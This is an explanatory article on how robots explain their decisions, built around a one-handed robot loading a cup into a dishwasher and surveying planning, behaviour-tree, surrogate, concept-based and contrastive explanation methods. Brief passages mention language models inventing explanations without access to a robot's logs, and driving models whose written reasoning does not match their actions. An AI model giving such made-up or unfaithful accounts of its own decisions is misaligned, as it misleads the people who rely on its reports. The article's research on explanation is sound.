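# The kinds of explanation a robot can give: how it decides, what it assumes and what it did

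## What a robot can explain, and the terms needed to describe it

Explainable robotics is the study of how a robot can give people the reasons for its behaviour. It is part of explainable AI, a field that developed largely around classifiers, which are programs that take one input, such as a medical scan, and return one label. A robot instead makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes what it can do next. Baier, Keane and colleagues note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) that methods built for classifiers can show which features of a scene led to an action, but not how that action serves the robot's longer-term goal.

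### The cup task

A robot with one hand stands in the hall of a house. There is a dirty cup on the kitchen table, the dishwasher is closed, and the robot has to put the cup inside it. Every action costs 1. The robot does the following:

1. go to the dishwasher
2. open it
3. go to the table
4. pick up the cup
5. go back to the dishwasher
6. load the cup

Its human teammate expected it to fetch the cup first, and wonders why it has gone to the dishwasher with nothing to put in.

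A *state* describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the task. Here it has three parts: where the robot is (hall, table or dishwasher), whether the door is open, and where the cup is (on the table, in the robot's hand, on the worktop beside the dishwasher, or inside the dishwasher). That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible states. In the *starting state*, the robot is in the hall, the door is closed and the cup is on the table. The *goal* is a condition that the last state has to meet, in this case that the cup is in the dishwasher, wherever the robot ends up.

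An *action* turns one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and its *effects* are the facts it changes.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | The robot is somewhere else | The robot is at that place |
| Open the dishwasher | The robot is at the dishwasher, the door is closed, the hand is empty | The door is open |
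| Pick up the cup | The robot is beside the cup, the hand is empty | The cup is in the hand |
| Put the cup on the worktop | The robot is at the dishwasher, the cup is in the hand | The cup is on the worktop, the hand is empty |
| Load the cup | The robot is at the dishwasher, the door is open, the cup is in the hand | The cup is in the dishwasher, the hand is empty |

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The shortest plan for the cup has six actions. The robot travels to the dishwasher, opens the door, travels to the table, picks up the cup, returns to the dishwasher and loads the cup. If it collects the cup first, it needs seven actions, because it arrives at a closed door with its only hand full and has to put the cup on the worktop, open the door and pick the cup up again. In the table of actions, opening the door requires an empty hand. Without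 that requirement, the robot could fetch the cup, open the door while holding it, and finish in five actions.

The starting state, the goal and the actions, with their preconditions, effects and costs, form the robot's *domain model*. This model drastically simplifies the real task. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, the robot maker Figure's account of its own system, describes difficulties that the model leaves out. A real robot often has to free dishes from a cluttered stack, turn them round or pass them from one arm to the other, and the racks leave it only centimetres to spare. Helix is a vision-language-action model, a learned network that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. Figure taught it to load the dishwasher by giving it new data, with no table of preconditions.

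Such a network learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state the robot may be in. A plan for the cup has six steps, while a policy has to cover all 24 states. If the teammate moves the cup to the worktop while the robot is on its way to the table, the plan fails at step four because the cup is no longer there to pick up. A policy still gives a next action, which is to go back to the dishwasher.

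Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, put all this into one line:

A : Π × τ ↦ π

Π (capital pi) is the planning problem, meaning the domain model. τ (tau) is a property the solution must have, such as the lowest possible cost. A is the planning method, and π is the plan or policy it returns. Inside Π, a transition function δ takes an action and a state and gives the next state and the cost of getting there: δ(a, s) = (s′, c). Applying δ to the six actions in turn from the starting state gives a state with the cup in the dishwasher and a total cost of 6.

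The plan depends on everything to the left of the arrow. If τ requires only a plan that works, the seven-action plan also qualifies. If Π lacks the empty-hand precondition, A returns the five-action plan, and the robot stops at the dishwasher door. The term *decision process* refers to whatever serves as A, whether a search program or a learned network.

### The person who asks

The *explainee* is the person who receives an explanation, here the teammate. Explainees range from a member of the household to the engineer who wrote the planner. Each has a *mental model*, which is what they believe about the robot's task, abilities and goals. In *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) stress that an explainee may understand the task differently from the robot, and so may interpret an explanation differently from how the robot's designers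 meant it.

The teammate in the kitchen has probably never thought about the robot's hand. In the teammate's mental model, the door opens whether or not the robot is holding something, so the sensible plan has five actions and the robot has wasted a trip. The teammate's conclusion follows from that model, so the explanation has to correct the model, which researchers call model reconciliation. A different teammate might know that the robot has one hand but not have counted the steps. That person needs the comparison of six steps with seven, because an explanation about the hand would tell them nothing new.

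The *foil* is the alternative a person has in mind when asking why. In "Why didn't you fetch the cup first?", the foil is fetching the cup first, which is not a complete plan. Chakraborti and colleagues would class it as a partial foil, which stands for every plan that fits the description, including both the five-action plan and the seven-action one here. People often leave the foil out. "Why did you do that?" then means something like "as opposed to anything else", and the robot has to guess which alternative the person would have found natural.

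For Chakraborti and colleagues, an explanation succeeds when the explainee can check either that the planning method would never return the foil or that the foil is no better than the robot's plan. The cup question needs both checks, because the five-action foil is impossible for a robot with one hand and the seven-action foil has a higher plan cost.

### Three things to explain

The robot could answer the teammate by describing its decision process, saying, "I compared the ways of doing this job and chose the best one." That may be true, but a warehouse robot could say the same, and it doesn't explain to the teammate why fetching the cup first is worse. An engineer who suspected a fault in the search would want much more detail about the process, including which plans the program examined and why it rejected them.

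Or the robot could explain its domain model: "I have one hand, and it has to be empty before I can open the door." This is true no matter which algorithm found the plan, and it is the fact the teammate didn't know.

The robot can also explain its observed behaviour: "I opened the dishwasher, then fetched the cup from the table and loaded it." Someone who was out of the room needs to know what the robot did before they can ask why. This explanation must be based on a record of what happened rather than on the plan, because the plan would contain the same six steps even if the door had jammed.

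People want to ask household robots questions of all these kinds. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing chores, including a video of two robots tidying a kitchen and filling a dishwasher. The participants gave 1,893 questions they would want to ask. The largest category, at 21.4%, was questions about details of what the robot had done. Another 12.6% were about the robot's abilities, which in planning terms means the actions in the domain model, and 5.4% were about how the robot had decided.

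Why-questions made up 9.8% of the questions, and 28% of those named an explicit alternative. In 23 cases people asked why the robot had done things in a particular order, as in the cup question. The videos lasted about 35 seconds on average and the participants never interacted with the robots, so these shares describe what onlookers ask. Someone who had lived with a robot for a year might well ask other things.

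A robot can answer the question "why?" in more than one way. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user who sends a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Asked why, the robot might reply that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning. Or it might reply that going to the pantry lets the user have a cold drink when going out later. The first reply gives a fact about the starting state, and the second gives a goal. Sakai and Nagai take this distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who separated "how come?" from "what for?".

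*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) ties each question word to a part of the planning problem: "what?" to the goal, "how?" to the plan, and "why?" to what the robot currently knows about its surroundings. That works for many questions, but "how?" can ask about either the plan ("How will you get the cup in?") or the decision process ("How did you come up with that?").

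### Two published divisions

Chakraborti and colleagues base their division on the formula, in which one can explain the algorithm (A), the model (Π) or the plan (π). Explanations of the algorithm, such as an interactive picture of the search tree that they cite, mostly help with debugging. Explanations drawn from the model do not depend on the algorithm, and they make up most of the work surveyed. Explanations based on the plan present the solution itself, usually by shortening a long plan, as when a robot narrates its route in more or less detail.

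Baier and colleagues (2026) divide the matter into the decision sequence with the factors behind it, the decision-making algorithm, and the environment as the robot's world model represents it. These are not rival schools, since Sarath Sreedharan is an author of both papers. Even so, the two schemes sort several ordinary questions about the cup differently:

| Question | Chakraborti and colleagues | Baier and colleagues |
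|---|---|---|
| How did you find this plan? | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| Why did you open the dishwasher? | Model | Decision sequence |
| What are you trying to achieve? | Model | Decision sequence |
| Can you open the door with a cup in your hand? | Model | Environment |
| What did you do while I was out? | Plan | Decision sequence |

"Why did you open the dishwasher?" is an instance of the question "Why is this action in the plan?" The standard way to answer it is to follow a chain of causal links from the action to the goal. Opening the door makes the door open, an open door is a precondition of loading the cup, and loading the cup achieves the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues classify explanations by what the answer draws on. They put this one under the model because every part of the answer comes from Π. Baier and colleagues mention the same technique but classify by what the question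 is about, so they put it under the decision sequence, which contains the action that puzzles the person.

The first scheme is more useful to someone building a robot, because it shows what information the robot needs before it can answer and where an answer falls short. For example, the chain of links explains why the robot opened the door at all, but not why it opened the door *first*. To explain the order, the robot must also cite the empty-hand precondition and the cost of the alternative.

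The 2026 division came out of a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany in September 2024, where participants proposed different divisions. Baier, Keane and colleagues report in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* that the planning researchers proposed algorithms, plans and models, almost the same division as in 2020. The specialists in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, proposed agent, environment and task. The seminar's summary listed the reward twice, once among the factors behind the decision sequence and once as part of the environment.

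The robotics group put failures under all three headings, depending on whether the fault lay in the sequence of decisions, in the robot's perception, reasoning and control, or in its sensors and motors. So nobody can classify the question "Why did you drop the cup?" until they know what went wrong. In 2026, Baier and colleagues still named a unified taxonomy as one of the critical next steps.

### Human-robot teaming

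Much of this research concerns human-robot teaming, in which people and robots carry out a joint activity. Banitalebi Dehkordi, Mansy and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability in Human-Robot Teaming*, distinguish three degrees of dependence between teammates. In pooled work, each does a separate job, as when the robot loads cups while the person sweeps the floor. In sequential work, one waits for the other; for example, the person scrapes the plates and the robot then loads them. In reciprocal work, each has special skills, the order is open, and the two have to coordinate as they go.

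The group, at Cardiff University, aimed for reciprocal work, in which a teammate who misreads the robot's next move gets in its way. They cite an experiment in which people in more interdependent teams performed better and came to see the robot as a collaborator rather than a tool. Those people also felt less stressed, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the group's model of teaming, the robot should explain itself whenever its plan differs from the one its teammate expected.

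*Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions* (Setchi, Banitalebi Dehkordi and Khan, 2020), an earlier paper from the same centre, lists what a robot may have to explain: its surroundings as it senses them, its interpretation of them, and its plans, actions and goals. The 2021 demonstration put a small part of that list into practice with Care-O-bot 4, a service robot. A man is repairing a piece of hardware and applying thermal paste. The robot is supposed to recognise this, predict that he will want to drive in screws next, and conclude that he will expect it to give him a screwdriver. It picks one up from the tools on the worktop, explains that it plans to hand it over, and listens for his reply. "No" means the moment is wrong. The robot offers the tool if he says "need", hands it over if he says "yes", and returns to its original position if he says "thank you".

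The robot did less of this on its own than the story suggests. Its modules were separate and only partly autonomous, and the researchers assumed the first step, recognizing the man's task, instead of having the robot do it. The laboratory had a motion-tracking system on its walls, but the scheme they describe for it only distinguishes work done with the right hand, the left hand or both.

The speech recognition also confused "no" with "now", which triggered the wrong parts of the program, so the robot could have withheld the screwdriver from a man who wanted it immediately. The researchers suspected that the robot's built-in microphone was the cause, because an external one on a PC gave more accurate results. They tried one scenario with one teammate and did not measure whether the explanation improved his understanding of the robot.

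Large language models have since made it much easier for a robot to hold an open conversation, so a present-day system need not depend on four keywords. The difficulty now is getting the content of the answer right. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the robot's logs and actual decision-making may make up an answer.

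## Explaining how the robot reaches its decisions

A description of how the robot decides covers more than one decision. If the description is correct, the person receiving it can also predict what the robot would do in new situations, for example if somebody has left the dishwasher open. How to produce such a description depends on what makes the decisions, which may be a search program, handwritten rules, or a network that learned from data.

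### Search trees

A planner finds a plan by trying out actions in its domain model and recording where they lead. This record forms a tree. The starting state is the root, every branch is an action, and every new state has branches of its own.

The tree for the cup starts with two branches, going to the dishwasher and going to the table. If the planner always continues from the state it reached in the fewest actions, it examines all 16 states within five actions of the start before it accepts a six-action plan. On the branch that follows the teammate's idea of fetching the cup first, the robot is at the open dishwasher with the cup in its hand after six actions. The branch that began with the door reached the same state in five, so the planner drops the longer one. An engineer can see in a picture of the tree exactly where the planner dropped the teammate's idea.

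A complete search tree is readable only for tiny problems. With ten cups instead of one, the kitchen has about 1.5 million states, and any picture has to leave out most of them. Baier and colleagues describe visualisations of the planning process as rare. They also mention explanations built for one search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good an action is by simulating many possible continuations. Explanations tied this closely to an algorithm may need rewriting whenever the engineers change it.

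### Behaviour trees

A *behaviour tree* is a controller that engineers usually write by hand. Its leaves are actions and yes-or-no checks, and the nodes above them determine which leaf runs next. A *sequence* node runs its children in order and stops if one fails. A *fallback* node tries its children in order until one succeeds. The robot goes through the tree from the top again and again, often many times a second, so it can react when something changes. A tree for the cup might look like this:

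- Fallback: get the cup into the dishwasher
  - Check: is the cup in the dishwasher?
  - Sequence: load the cup
    - Fallback: get the door open
      - Check: is the door open?
      - Sequence: go to the dishwasher, open it
    - Fallback: get hold of the cup
      - Check: is the cup in the hand?
      - Sequence: go to the cup, pick it up
    - Go to the dishwasher
    - Put the cup in

The robot is on its way to the dishwasher when the teammate asks what is going on. The active branch runs from that action up through "get the door open" and "load the cup". Reading the branch from the bottom up gives the answer, "I'm going to the dishwasher to open the door, so that I can load the cup." The failed check supplies the condition, which is that the door is closed. This account is exact because the tree is the controller itself, not an imitation of it.

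But the tree, like a chain of causal links, doesn't show why the steps are in that order. The engineer didn't write down that the door comes before the cup because the robot has one hand.

Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, describe earlier work that treats a robot's whole decision process as a single behaviour tree and generates answers from it using fixed templates or a language model. They object that this leaves no room for explainers suited to particular parts of the robot. For example, "Go to the dishwasher" is one leaf of the tree, but on a real robot a whole navigation program carries it out, and the tree contains nothing about how that program picks a route.

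### Saliency maps and finite-state machines

A learned policy has no written rules to read. One way to study it is with a *saliency map*, a picture of which parts of the camera image affect the network's output. Chakraborti and colleagues list maps based on perturbation among the methods for explaining learned policies. To make one, a program blurs or covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. If covering the dishwasher door changes the output most, the door is highlighted on the map. The engineer then knows that the network uses the door, but not whether it responds to the door being closed or being in the way.

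A *finite-state machine* can show how a policy develops over time. Some networks carry a memory from one moment to the next, stored as a long list of numbers. Chakraborti and colleagues cite work that turns such a network into a Moore machine, a diagram in which each node has one action and each observation leads along an arrow to the next node. To build the diagram, researchers can round the memory and the observations to a small number of values and record which follows which. The cup routine would become a chain of six nodes, with arrows showing what the robot has to observe before it moves on. Rounding loses information, so two memories that the network treats differently in some rare case may end up in the same node.

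### A surrogate for the cup robot

A *surrogate model* is a simple model trained to imitate a complex decision process so that people can explain that process. Suppose the cup robot has a learned policy that takes a shortest route to the goal from every state. An engineer can build a surrogate for this policy in four steps.

The engineer logs the robot's states and actions while it does the job 100 times from the usual starting state. The robot takes the same six actions each time, so the log has 600 rows. Each row records where the robot was, whether the door was open, where the cup was and what the robot did next.

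**Fit the tree.** A program looks for yes-or-no questions that sort the rows by action. This decision tree, written out as a table, gets every row right:

| Door | Cup in hand? | Robot's position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | (not asked) | Not at the dishwasher | Go to the dishwasher |
| Closed | (not asked) | At the dishwasher | Open it |
| Open | No | Not at the table | Go to the table |
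| Open | No | At the table | Pick up the cup |
| Open | Yes | Not at the dishwasher | Go to the dishwasher |
| Open | Yes | At the dishwasher | Load the cup |

The tree agrees with the robot on every decision in the log, but the log contains only six of the 18 states the robot can get into before the cup is in the dishwasher. Over all 18, the tree agrees with the policy in 14 (78%), including one state where two actions are equally good and the tree picks one of them. Three of the four misses happen when the door is open and the cup is on the worktop, because the tree checks whether the cup is on the table. The fourth happens when the robot is standing at the closed dishwasher with the cup in its hand. The policy has the robot put the cup down, but the tree has it open the door.

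For the robot in the hall, a short path through the tree gives the rule that if the door is closed and the robot isn't at the dishwasher, it goes there. That rule is true of the policy in every state. The next rule is that the robot opens the door whenever it is in front of the door, which is false when its hand is full. The teammate already believes this false rule, so here a surrogate with a perfect score on its log would confirm the mistake.

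*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to two robot boats on the Charles River in Boston. The boats ran on a company's existing control program, and the researchers wanted explanations that didn't require a deep understanding of it. They logged ten simulated missions of 22.5 minutes each, which gave 5,056 rows of data. Each row had five features, such as the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle, and a label for one of six behaviours, such as transit or survey. A decision tree with at most 15 leaves was around 90% accurate, about the same as more complex models.

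On 1,331 rows from a real trial, the agreement rose to 99%. The trial was probably easier because it left out holding position, a behaviour the tree had sometimes confused with others in simulation. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that many of the errors came from an unlogged internal variable in the control program. In one of their four example scenes, the framework gave a false explanation because a logged variable didn't reflect that the survey had already begun.

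They also compared two ways of getting reasons from the same tree. The first lists the features on the path, as in the cup example. The second computes Shapley values, which divide the difference between the model's current prediction and its average prediction among the features. In the scene with the false explanation, the path used three features, but the Shapley values assigned the whole difference to one. So even when a surrogate predicts the right action, the stated reason can depend on the method used to extract it.

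### Asking a policy when it does something

Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published a method in 2017 that answers questions such as "When do you open the dishwasher?" Baier and colleagues count it among the methods that summarise a policy in symbolic rules. A programmer supplies a list of facts with a phrase for each, such as "the door is closed". The program collects the states in which the policy chooses the action in question. It then searches for a short combination of facts that is true in all of those states and no others, and joins the matching phrases into a sentence.

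The cup policy opens the door in two of the 18 states. In both, the robot is at the closed dishwasher, with the cup on the table in one and on the worktop in the other. Three facts distinguish these states from the other 16, so the robot answers, "I open the dishwasher when I'm next to it, the door is closed and my hand is empty." The teammate didn't know that the robot's hand had to be empty. The surrogate lacked this condition only because its log covered too few states, and a tree fitted to all 18 would also have included it.

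Other answers are harder to follow. Asked "When do you go to the dishwasher?", the robot answers "When I'm somewhere else, and either the door is closed or the cup isn't on the table." With more objects in the kitchen, such answers soon get too long to say aloud. They also describe when the robot acts but not why, and they can only use facts the programmer thought to put on the list.

### Robots that decide in stages or modules

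The surrogates so far imitate the robot's final choice in a single step. If the robot chooses in stages, the explanation can follow those stages. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) built a robot that joins group conversations. Once the robot has decided to speak, a network may first choose between starting something new and responding, then the type of remark, such as a question, and finally whether to address one person or the whole group. The input is 158 numbers about the conversation, including who has spoken to whom and for how long.

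Nigro and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate tree to each stage and had the language model GPT-5.4 turn the trees' paths into sentences. For comparison, they built a flat version in which a network directly picks one of ten combinations of remark and addressee, and a single tree imitates the network. Splitting the decision into stages did not significantly change how well the networks predicted the right behaviour.

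Twenty people then judged the explanations online, using clips of the robot talking to two people in an imagined shopping mall. Shown both explanations for the same clip, they chose the one in stages 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times. In the other cases they accepted both or neither. But the two explanations' satisfaction scores, 3.59 and 3.34, did not differ significantly. In another task, the clip stopped just before the robot spoke, and participants had to predict what kind of remark it would make and to whom. They did no better with either explanation than with none. Nigro and colleagues think the task may have been too hard, since several remarks were often plausible. With only 20 participants, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

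HEXAR follows the robot's software instead. Love and colleagues tested it on TIAGo, a wheeled robot working in a flat, and gave each of five modules an explainer of its own:

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs, with repetitive lines removed |
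| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that an utterance took too long |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds what would have had to be different for the request to succeed |
| Pizza recommender | A method called LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most to the choice |

People who ask "Why didn't you bring it?" don't know which module was responsible, so HEXAR has a selector. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, the selector calls the explainer for that module. Otherwise a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question. Love and colleagues set up 20 situations, with three versions of the task and three questions for each, and compared HEXAR with two alternatives on the resulting 180 cases:

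| | HEXAR | One language model reading everything | All five explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Root cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The merged version shows how extra information can make an explanation worse. In one case the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. The merged explanation gave this reason but also cited a nonexistent fault in the plan.

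The selector chose correctly in 179 of the 180 cases, but the test favoured it because each situation had only one recorded root cause. This version of HEXAR calls only one explainer, so it would explain only part of a failure with causes in two modules. Three of the authors scored the explanations without knowing which system had produced them. All the language-model work used Phi-4, a fairly small model that fits on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes when given everything at once.

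### Concepts inside a driving planner

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is part of the robot's decision process, unlike a surrogate, which stays outside the robot and can be wrong about it. MIT and the driverless-car company Motional published CW-Net in *Nature* in September 2026. A learned driving planner condenses its sensor data into an internal summary and then scores possible paths for the car. CW-Net goes between those two stages. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained it on 130 million driving scenes with labels such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". It turns the internal summary into a value for each label, and the last stage has to use those values when it picks a path. The person in the car sees the values on a screen. According to Tomov (2026) in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving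 Car*, Motional's account of the project, a planner with CW-Net differs from leading planners by less than 1% in driving ability.

In one test the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", so the planner was reacting to a vehicle that wasn't there.

In another test the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more careful. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's sensors had picked up the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive that information, and a backup braking system had stopped the car. The researchers established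 this afterwards, and the driver couldn't have learned all of it from the screen alone.

CW-Net can only display concepts that people chose in advance, and it sometimes assigns them wrongly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a planner's internal numbers as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers edited camera images to check what the features responded to, and altered single features to change the planned path in predictable ways. This method doesn't require a list of concepts beforehand, but someone has to work out what each feature stands for, so it is a tool for engineers.

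### Reasoning written out with the movement

Developers can train a vision-language-action model, the kind of network Figure's robot uses to load a dishwasher, to produce written reasons as well as movements. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model that produces a path for the car and a text describing the causes of its decision. NVIDIA recommends using the text for safety audits and to build trust.

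*Align2Act* (2025), which plans with a language model that receives the traffic situation as text, puts the format in a formula:

Y = {I, T}

The input describes the car's surroundings, its state, its motion system and the planning instructions. The output is a chain of reasoning steps and a trajectory. The steps are written in readable language so that somebody can trace the decision later.

In other designs, the text also affects how the vehicle drives. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) observes that most earlier systems used written reasoning only as an accompanying explanation. In its design, the reasoning is a separate intermediate step from which another component plans the motion. *GridDriver* (November 2026) predicts the path, the driving indicators and the explanation together. Its researchers found that changing the language influenced the planned path, but also that the reasoning was not always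 consistent or properly tied to what was on the road. They ran it in real time on a research vehicle without letting it steer.

For the cup, a text of this kind might read, "The dishwasher is closed and I have one hand, so I'll open it before I fetch the cup." This gives the teammate a very good answer, but it doesn't show whether the network really went to the dishwasher for that reason.

### Developers and other users

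Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish end users, the designers who write the domain model, and the designers of the algorithm. They consider explanations of the algorithm useful only to the last group, mainly for debugging. A robot's human teammate would have to learn how planners work before getting anything from a search tree, and could do little with what it showed.

Decisions are harder to explain to operators of remote robots, who are professionals but often know little about the software. Gavriilidis and colleagues warn that an operator may abort a mission because a valid behaviour looks wrong. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a thesis from Heriot-Watt University, where part of the boat project took place, developed surrogate-based explanations for people supervising underwater robots over poor connections. It also identified which styles of explanation most improved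 the supervisors' awareness of the situation.

CW-Net provides the strongest evidence against limiting these explanations to developers. The Rundown reports one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 participants that compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. The explanations helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events in the larger study. Non-experts can evidently use information about a decision process if it is in words they already know.

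The HiBRIDGE study also used plain-language explanations, but familiar words were not enough. The difference may be due to the task. A car that might brake has few options, and the display changes with the road, whereas the conversational robot had ten kinds of behaviour to choose from and several often made sense. CW-Net is also not yet ready for ordinary drivers. Its makers call it a proof of concept tested with one type of planner. They say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen and that a commercial version must not distract them.

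Some systems for ordinary users avoid the problem by not describing the process at all. LINGO-1, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2023, gives a running commentary on the driving. Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking* explains that Wayve trained it on remarks by expert drivers, such as that they were slowing down because a car was merging into their lane. The passenger hears a reason for one action but learns nothing about how the network works. HEXAR's answers are similar. Someone waiting for coffee needs to know that the robot is still plugged in, while the developer also needs to know which module reported it and where to find the log.

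## Explaining why the robot chose one action over another

A teammate can know every fact in the robot's domain model and still not see why it goes to the dishwasher with an empty hand. They know that it has one hand and that the door is closed, but they haven't worked out that it needs that hand to open the door. As Chakraborti and colleagues describe it, the planner derives the plan π from the domain model Π, while the person, starting from the same Π, does not. The explanation has to supply the missing steps of reasoning, but it needn't add any facts about the kitchen.

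### Causal links

The chain of causal links that leads from an action to the goal has a precise form. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines each link as a set of three things:

⟨producer, fact, consumer⟩

The producer is an action that makes the fact true. The consumer is a later action that has the fact as a precondition. The six-action plan for the cup contains these links:

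| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the dishwasher | The robot is at the dishwasher | Open the dishwasher |
| Open the dishwasher | The door is open | Load the cup |
| Go to the table | The robot is beside the cup | Pick up the cup |
| Pick up the cup | The cup is in the hand | Load the cup |
| Go back to the dishwasher | The robot is at the dishwasher | Load the cup |
| Load the cup | The cup is in the dishwasher | None: this is the goal |

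*Textual Representation of Plan Explanations*, a set of slides on one such system, defines an action as necessary if it achieves the goal or supplies a fact to another necessary action. Loading the cup is necessary because it achieves the goal. Opening the door is necessary because the robot can't load the cup until the door is open, and the first trip is necessary because the robot can't open the door from the hall. Following the chain from the first trip to the goal gives the same answer as the behaviour tree, that the robot went to the dishwasher to open it so that it could load the cup.

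In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (2012), Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues built such answers as proofs in formal logic. The proofs guarantee that an explanation is correct according to the planner's own model, and the first experiments suggested that a program can find them in real time. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* describes a system based on this work that translates the proofs into English or German. The system also answers questions about why one action has to come before another. In the cup example, the answer would be that the robot needs an empty hand to open the door, and picking up the cup fills that hand.

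Text like this seems to help people. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) generated descriptions of plans with causal explanations, and shortened them by merging actions that concern the same objects. In a survey, the explanations helped people answer questions about the plan.

But causal links can justify a bad plan as easily as a good one. In the seven-action plan, the robot fetches the cup first and has to put it on the worktop. This frees its hand to open the door, and opening the door allows it to load the cup. Every action in the plan has a chain like this, so a robot that had chosen it could justify each step without mentioning that a shorter plan existed.

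Even pointless actions can pass the test. Suppose the robot stands at the open dishwasher with the cup in its hand, puts the cup on the worktop, picks it up again and loads it. Putting the cup down leaves the hand empty, which it must be to pick the cup up, and picking it up puts it back in the hand for loading. The plan fails if you delete only one of these two actions, but it still works if you delete both.

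### Comparing the plan with the person's alternative

A contrastive explanation compares the robot's choice with an alternative, called the foil. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first studied what people ask when they already understand the domain model. They showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers classed 89.9% of all the questions as contrastive questions about a particular decision.

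The onlookers in Wachowiak and colleagues' study had no such knowledge of the robots' models, and a far smaller share of their questions were why-questions. People who don't know what a robot can do probably ask about that first. The way Krarup and colleagues sorted the questions also matters, because almost any "Why did you do that?" fits their largest category, "Why is this action in the plan, rather than not in it?", which had 75 questions. Another 35 questions asked why the plan had one action at a certain point instead of a different one, and ten were about the order of two actions.

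To answer such questions, Krarup and colleagues have the planner solve a second problem:

1. Turn the question into a constraint φ (phi), a condition that the foil meets and the robot's plan does not.
2. Build the constraint into the domain model. The result, written Π × φ, allows only those plans for Π that also satisfy φ.
3. Run the same planner on the restricted model.
4. Check the new plan against the original model, then show the person both plans.

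The person can then ask about the new plan, adding another constraint, and continue until they are satisfied. In their review, Marfil and colleagues also say that people come to understand a robot's plan through a series of questions and answers.

The second step, which the researchers call *compilation*, uses only the ordinary parts of a domain model. To force an action into the plan, the program adds a new fact, such as "the robot has done this", makes it an effect of the action and includes it in the goal. To forbid an action, the program adds the fact "the robot has not done this". This fact starts out true, the action makes it false, and the goal requires it to be true. The result is just another planning problem, so nobody has to modify the planner.

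### Six actions against seven

The teammate asks, "Why did you open the dishwasher before you picked up the cup, rather than after?" The constraint is that the robot must pick up the cup before it opens the door. A simple way to compile this is to add the fact "the robot has picked up the cup". The fact is false at the start, picking up the cup makes it true, and opening the door now has it as an extra precondition. The planner returns the plan on the right:

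| Step | The robot's plan | With the cup first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the dishwasher | Go to the table |
| 2 | Open it | Pick up the cup |
| 3 | Go to the table | Go to the dishwasher |
| 4 | Pick up the cup | Put the cup on the worktop |
| 5 | Go back to the dishwasher | Open the dishwasher |
| 6 | Load the cup | Pick up the cup again |
| 7 | | Load the cup |

The teammate was right that fetching the cup first saves a trip, since the robot travels twice instead of three times. But putting the cup down and picking it up again takes two extra actions, so the plan is one action longer.

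You can work this out in your head for one cup, but for larger tasks the comparison can reveal things that are hard to foresee. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two robots called Tom and Jerry move two pallets in a small warehouse. After preparing both shelves, Tom drives to an empty spot, which looks like a wasted journey. If the person forbids that journey, the plan takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20, because Tom would block the shelf that Jerry has to reach and would have to deliver the second pallet itself.

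Another question about the warehouse involves the same trap as the cup. A robot can't prepare a shelf while it is carrying a pallet. If Tom picks up a pallet when it should be preparing a shelf, both robots will be carrying pallets with no shelf ready, so they can never finish.

### What users thought of the comparison

Krarup and colleagues tested their program on 20 volunteers, who used it to make sense of the warehouse plan. The volunteers were split into two groups of ten, and both groups could ask questions and see the alternative plans. For one group, the program also highlighted the differences in colour and displayed the costs. This group spent an average of 24.2 minutes on the task and asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 21.1 minutes and 3.7 questions in the other group. Its median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other group.

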